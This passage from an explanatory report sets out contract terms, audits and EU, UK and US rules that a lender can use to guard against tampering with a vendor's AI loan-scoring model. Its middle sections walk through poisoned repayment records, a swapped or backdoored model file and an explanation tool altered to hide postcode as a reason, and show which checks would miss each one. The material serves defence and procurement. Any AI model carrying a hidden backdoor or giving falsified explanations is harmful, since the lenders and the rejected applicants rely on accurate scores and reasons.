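An audit can examine parts of the vendor's work that the lender can't see. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls for independent assessments of training environments, data pipelines and deployment at least once a year. The companion *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) adds assessments after significant changes and calls for assessors who are independent of the teams that develop and run the system. A vendor might argue that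 its own audit department qualifies, so the lender's contract should specify an outside firm. The auditor's report gives evidence for its findings, but the auditor works from samples and may not closely examine most of the year's twelve models.

In an incident notice clause, the vendor promises to tell the lender within a fixed time of suspecting an attack. The lender can usually check the timing only afterwards, by having an auditor compare the vendor's internal messages with the date it notified the lender. The clause doesn't require the vendor to report an attack it hasn't noticed.

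Compensation has a different weakness. Suppose a poisoned model approves 300 bad loans of $12,000 each, and the lender recovers 40% of the money. Its loss is

300 × $12,000 × 0.6 = $2.16 million

If the lender pays the vendor $1 million a year and the contract limits compensation to one year's fees, the lender bears $1.16 million of the $2.16 million loss itself. A higher limit helps if only one lender suffers a loss. But all 40 lenders use the same model, and if each loses as much, the total is $86.4 million, more than twice the vendor's yearly income from them. Their compensation would then depend more on the vendor's insurance and assets than on the limit in the contract.

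The lender also has to prove what caused the loss. Without provenance records, it may be impossible to tell an attack from an ordinary decline in the model's performance, according to Foley & Lardner's guide. The contract could therefore presume the vendor responsible if the vendor can't produce the records it promised to keep.

### A one-page schedule for the lender

A schedule is a contract annex that turns general promises into deadlines and numbers. The figures here are invented, but each has a reason.

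| Commitment | Deadline or threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Summary of the lender's records 5 working days before each retraining; the vendor explains every mismatch and waits if there are more than 10 | A patient attacker might change only 20 records a month |
| AI bill of materials | With every release, including hashes for the explanation tool and evaluation harness | Monthly updates soon make an old list wrong |
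| Signed releases | Every file; the lender installs nothing that fails the check | One changed file can be enough for an attack |
| Notice of changes | 5 working days for the monthly model, 20 for a new language model or explanation method, a phone call for urgent fixes | The lender needs time to run the new version beside the old one |
| Limits on retraining | Repayment records for the loan model only; deletion within 30 days of the contract's end | Staff questions and documents may contain text from outsiders |
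| Testing access | 500 held-back loans per release; investigate below 88% accuracy, reject below 86% | If true accuracy is 90%, chance causes about one needless investigation a year and very few rejections |
| Incident notice | A phone call within 24 hours of suspicion, a written report within 72 | Each day of delay affects 10,000 decisions |
| Retained versions | 24 monthly versions, any of them running again within 4 hours; two rehearsals a year | A slow attack may stay hidden for most of a year |
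| Audit | Yearly, and within 30 days of a serious incident, by an outside firm that the lenders choose | The vendor shouldn't pick its own examiner |
| Compensation | Direct losses up to three years' fees, backed by insurance; no limit if the vendor conceals an incident | $3 million covers the $2.16 million example |

### Testing the schedule on three attacks

If an attacker uses the lender's account to change 200 defaulted loans to "repaid", the summary shows 200 mismatches. The vendor then has to postpone the retraining, so the false records never reach a model.

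The schedule protects this lender much less if the stolen account belongs to another lender. This lender's summary is correct, and the poisoned July model arrives with a valid signature. Once somebody discovers the false records, the vendor can use their provenance to identify the affected models. This lender then returns to the June version and reviews the loans from the broker the attacker favoured. To prevent such an attack, the vendor has to make the same comparison with all 40 customers, so the schedule should require that and the auditor should confirm it.

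The vendor may also refuse to pay on the grounds that the other lender lost control of its account. The schedule should therefore make the vendor responsible for all the data it accepts for training. The lender should also limit its own liability, because attackers may next use its account to harm the other 39.

The lender's checks also catch only some swaps of the model file. If an intruder replaces the July file on the download server, the signature check fails and the lender keeps running the June model. If he replaces it before the vendor signs it, the file passes the signature check, and the 500 test loans probably won't reveal a backdoor. Suppose the vendor discovers the swap after nine days, when the lender has already made 90,000 decisions with the swapped model. If the lender returns to the June version within four hours of the call, it makes no more than about 1,700 further decisions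 with the swapped model.

An extra clause could close part of this gap. It would require the training system to record the model's hash as soon as training ends, in a log that the release staff can't edit, and the auditor to compare that hash with the signed one. An intruder who controls the training system could still get around this check.

The schedule is least effective against a compromised explanation tool. Suppose an intruder alters the tool before the vendor signs it, so that it never lists postcode as a reason. The loan scores stay the same, and the model still passes every accuracy test. The lender can run a second explanation tool, but tools such as LIME and SHAP often disagree even without tampering, so the contract can't treat disagreement as a breach.

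A more specific test is to change only the postcode on 200 old applications. If at least 20 scores move by 5 points or more, and the explanation tool doesn't list postcode for any of the 200, the vendor has five working days to explain why. This result entitles the lender to an investigation, but it doesn't prove tampering, because other inputs may matter more for those applicants.

Restoring an earlier version of the tool corrects only future explanations. If the lender declines 40% of applicants, it sends about 120,000 refusals in a 30-day month, and it may have to correct the reasons in all of them. To correct them, it needs to know which versions of the model and the tool produced each letter, so the schedule should cover old versions of the explanation tool as well as the model. Replacing the letters at $2 each would cost $240,000, which the compensation clause should include.

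### What the law requires, and from when

For a lender in the European Union, the most relevant law is Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for credit assessment, and an amendment in July 2026 moved their deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 15 therefore did not yet bind the vendor in October 2026. For high-risk AI in certain regulated products, the deadline is 2 August 2028, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

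When it does, the vendor will need measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data and pre-trained components. *Article 15*, as reproduced online by the European Commission, also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could happen when the July model learns from loans that the June model approved. The cybersecurity duty concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", so it doesn't address a dishonest vendor. The article also doesn't name testing or explanation tools.

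A system already on the market before the deadline comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could argue that monthly retraining changes the weights but not the design, and the amended provision doesn't settle the point. A European lender that buys before December 2027 would be safer copying Article 15's requirements into its contract.

A related duty in Article 25, which has the same deadlines, requires the vendor of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of models, tools or components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The amendments also introduced fines for vendors and suppliers that breach this duty. The duty could apply to an explanation tool from another company, but it doesn't apply to tools published under a free and open-source licence, such as LIME and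 SHAP.

The company behind the assistant's language model may already have duties under Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers of these models must report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them.

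Providers can sign the EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) to show how they comply. Its security commitment aims to prevent unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. The commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, so some language models the vendor buys may not come with this protection. Signatories also promise to answer necessary questions from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days, though they can withhold trade secrets. The vendor could use the answers to fill gaps in its AI bill of materials.

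The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a network. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its product rules follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or a month after the fuller report for an incident. The duties extend to older products still on sale and to attacks on outside components, once the manufacturer confirms that its product is affected.

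Freshfields, a law firm, explains that an incident is severe if it could impair a product's protection of important data or functions, or could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems. A swapped model file that contains malicious code therefore qualifies. It is less clear whether a file with altered weights but no malicious code does, though loan scoring is arguably an important function. False repayment records may not qualify. Manufacturers send the reports to public authorities through a central platform. The Act also requires them to inform affected users but sets no deadline in hours, so the lender still needs the 24-hour clause in its schedule.

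The UK code is voluntary, even though it uses "shall" for its main provisions. The government wrote it as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025, followed by a European standard, EN 304 223. The two ETSI documents and NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks bind a vendor only if a law or contract refers to them. A contract that refers to the NIST taxonomy should name the edition, since Foley & Lardner's guide still cites the one from January 2024.

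In April 2025, the White House budget office issued purchasing rules for US federal agencies (memorandum M-25-22). The rules require agencies to prohibit vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. A private lender can copy that term into its own contracts, but the memorandum gives the lender no rights.

### How specific the published terms are

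Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists several sets of model clauses for AI, including ones from the EU, the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition. The EU's clauses build on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a buyer who wants protection for testing and explanation tools should check whether the clauses go beyond Article 15. The Cloud Security Alliance's controls cover model weights in more detail. Auditors have to confirm that developers sign model files, track their versions and validate them before deployment. They also check that developers test for poisoning and document what changed since the previous version.

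| Source of the terms | Poisoned data | Weights | Testing and explanation tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Names it and requires suitable measures | Names poisoned pre-trained components | Does not name them |
| UK government | Sources and dates for public data; repeated checks when models learn from feedback | Hashes for model components | Protects test data from unauthorised access; general rules for software |
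| Cloud Security Alliance, development and testing controls | Tests for poisoning | Signing, version control and validation | Requires security tests, but no check for tampering with the test tools |
| Foley & Lardner | Data history; notice of integrity problems | Model history; protection against tampering | General terms for software components |

All four sources deal with poisoned data more directly than with corrupted tools. A lender that wants the contract to cover its evaluation harness and explanation tool will probably have to name them in it.

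### Vendors' objections

Vendors have good reason to resist some of these terms, because their data sources and training methods may be their main advantage over competitors. Provenance records can reveal a great deal about these, though hashes and signatures reveal almost nothing. Where a vendor can't disclose details directly, Foley & Lardner's guide suggests escrow, in which a neutral party holds the documents and releases them only under agreed conditions. It also suggests a third-party security review, or fuller disclosure to a few people under strict confidentiality.

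In a third-party review, the auditor could read the vendor's training records and tell the lender only which promises the vendor had broken. The EU has a comparable arrangement for its own investigations. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors, and the Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. However, an auditor that stores many vendors' secrets becomes an attractive target for attackers, as Drift did by storing its customers' tokens. It would be safer for the auditor to read the records on the vendor's premises and take away only its findings.

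The objection about cost is strongest if every customer wants its own audit. If 40 lenders each commissioned a $200,000 audit every year, they would spend $8 million a year in total, and the vendor's engineers would have to answer the same questions repeatedly. One shared audit would cost each lender $5,000. The lenders should choose the auditor together, because a firm that depends on the vendor for next year's work has a reason to be lenient. The drawback of sharing an audit is that all 40 lenders would miss any problem the auditor overlooked.

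Vendors also worry that their disclosures will help attackers. An attacker could use an AI bill of materials to find outdated libraries to exploit, and 40 confidential copies are more likely to leak than one. But an intruder already inside the vendor can compile the same list, and a lender without it can't react quickly to a newly discovered flaw. Sharing the list confidentially therefore seems worth the risk. The vendor should show its filter rules only to the auditor, since they would help an attacker get poisoned data past the filter. For the same reason, the lender should keep its 500 test loans from the vendor, which means it needs a way to run the test on the lender's own servers.

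A single lender may not have the bargaining power to get all ten commitments. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and advises buyers of off-the-shelf products to compare the vendor's standard terms with their own requirements. The lender could start with signatures on every file, permission to keep old versions, and the right to test each release on its own loans. These place little burden on the vendor, and the lender can check them without help. It can then join the other lenders to negotiate the audit and the compensation.
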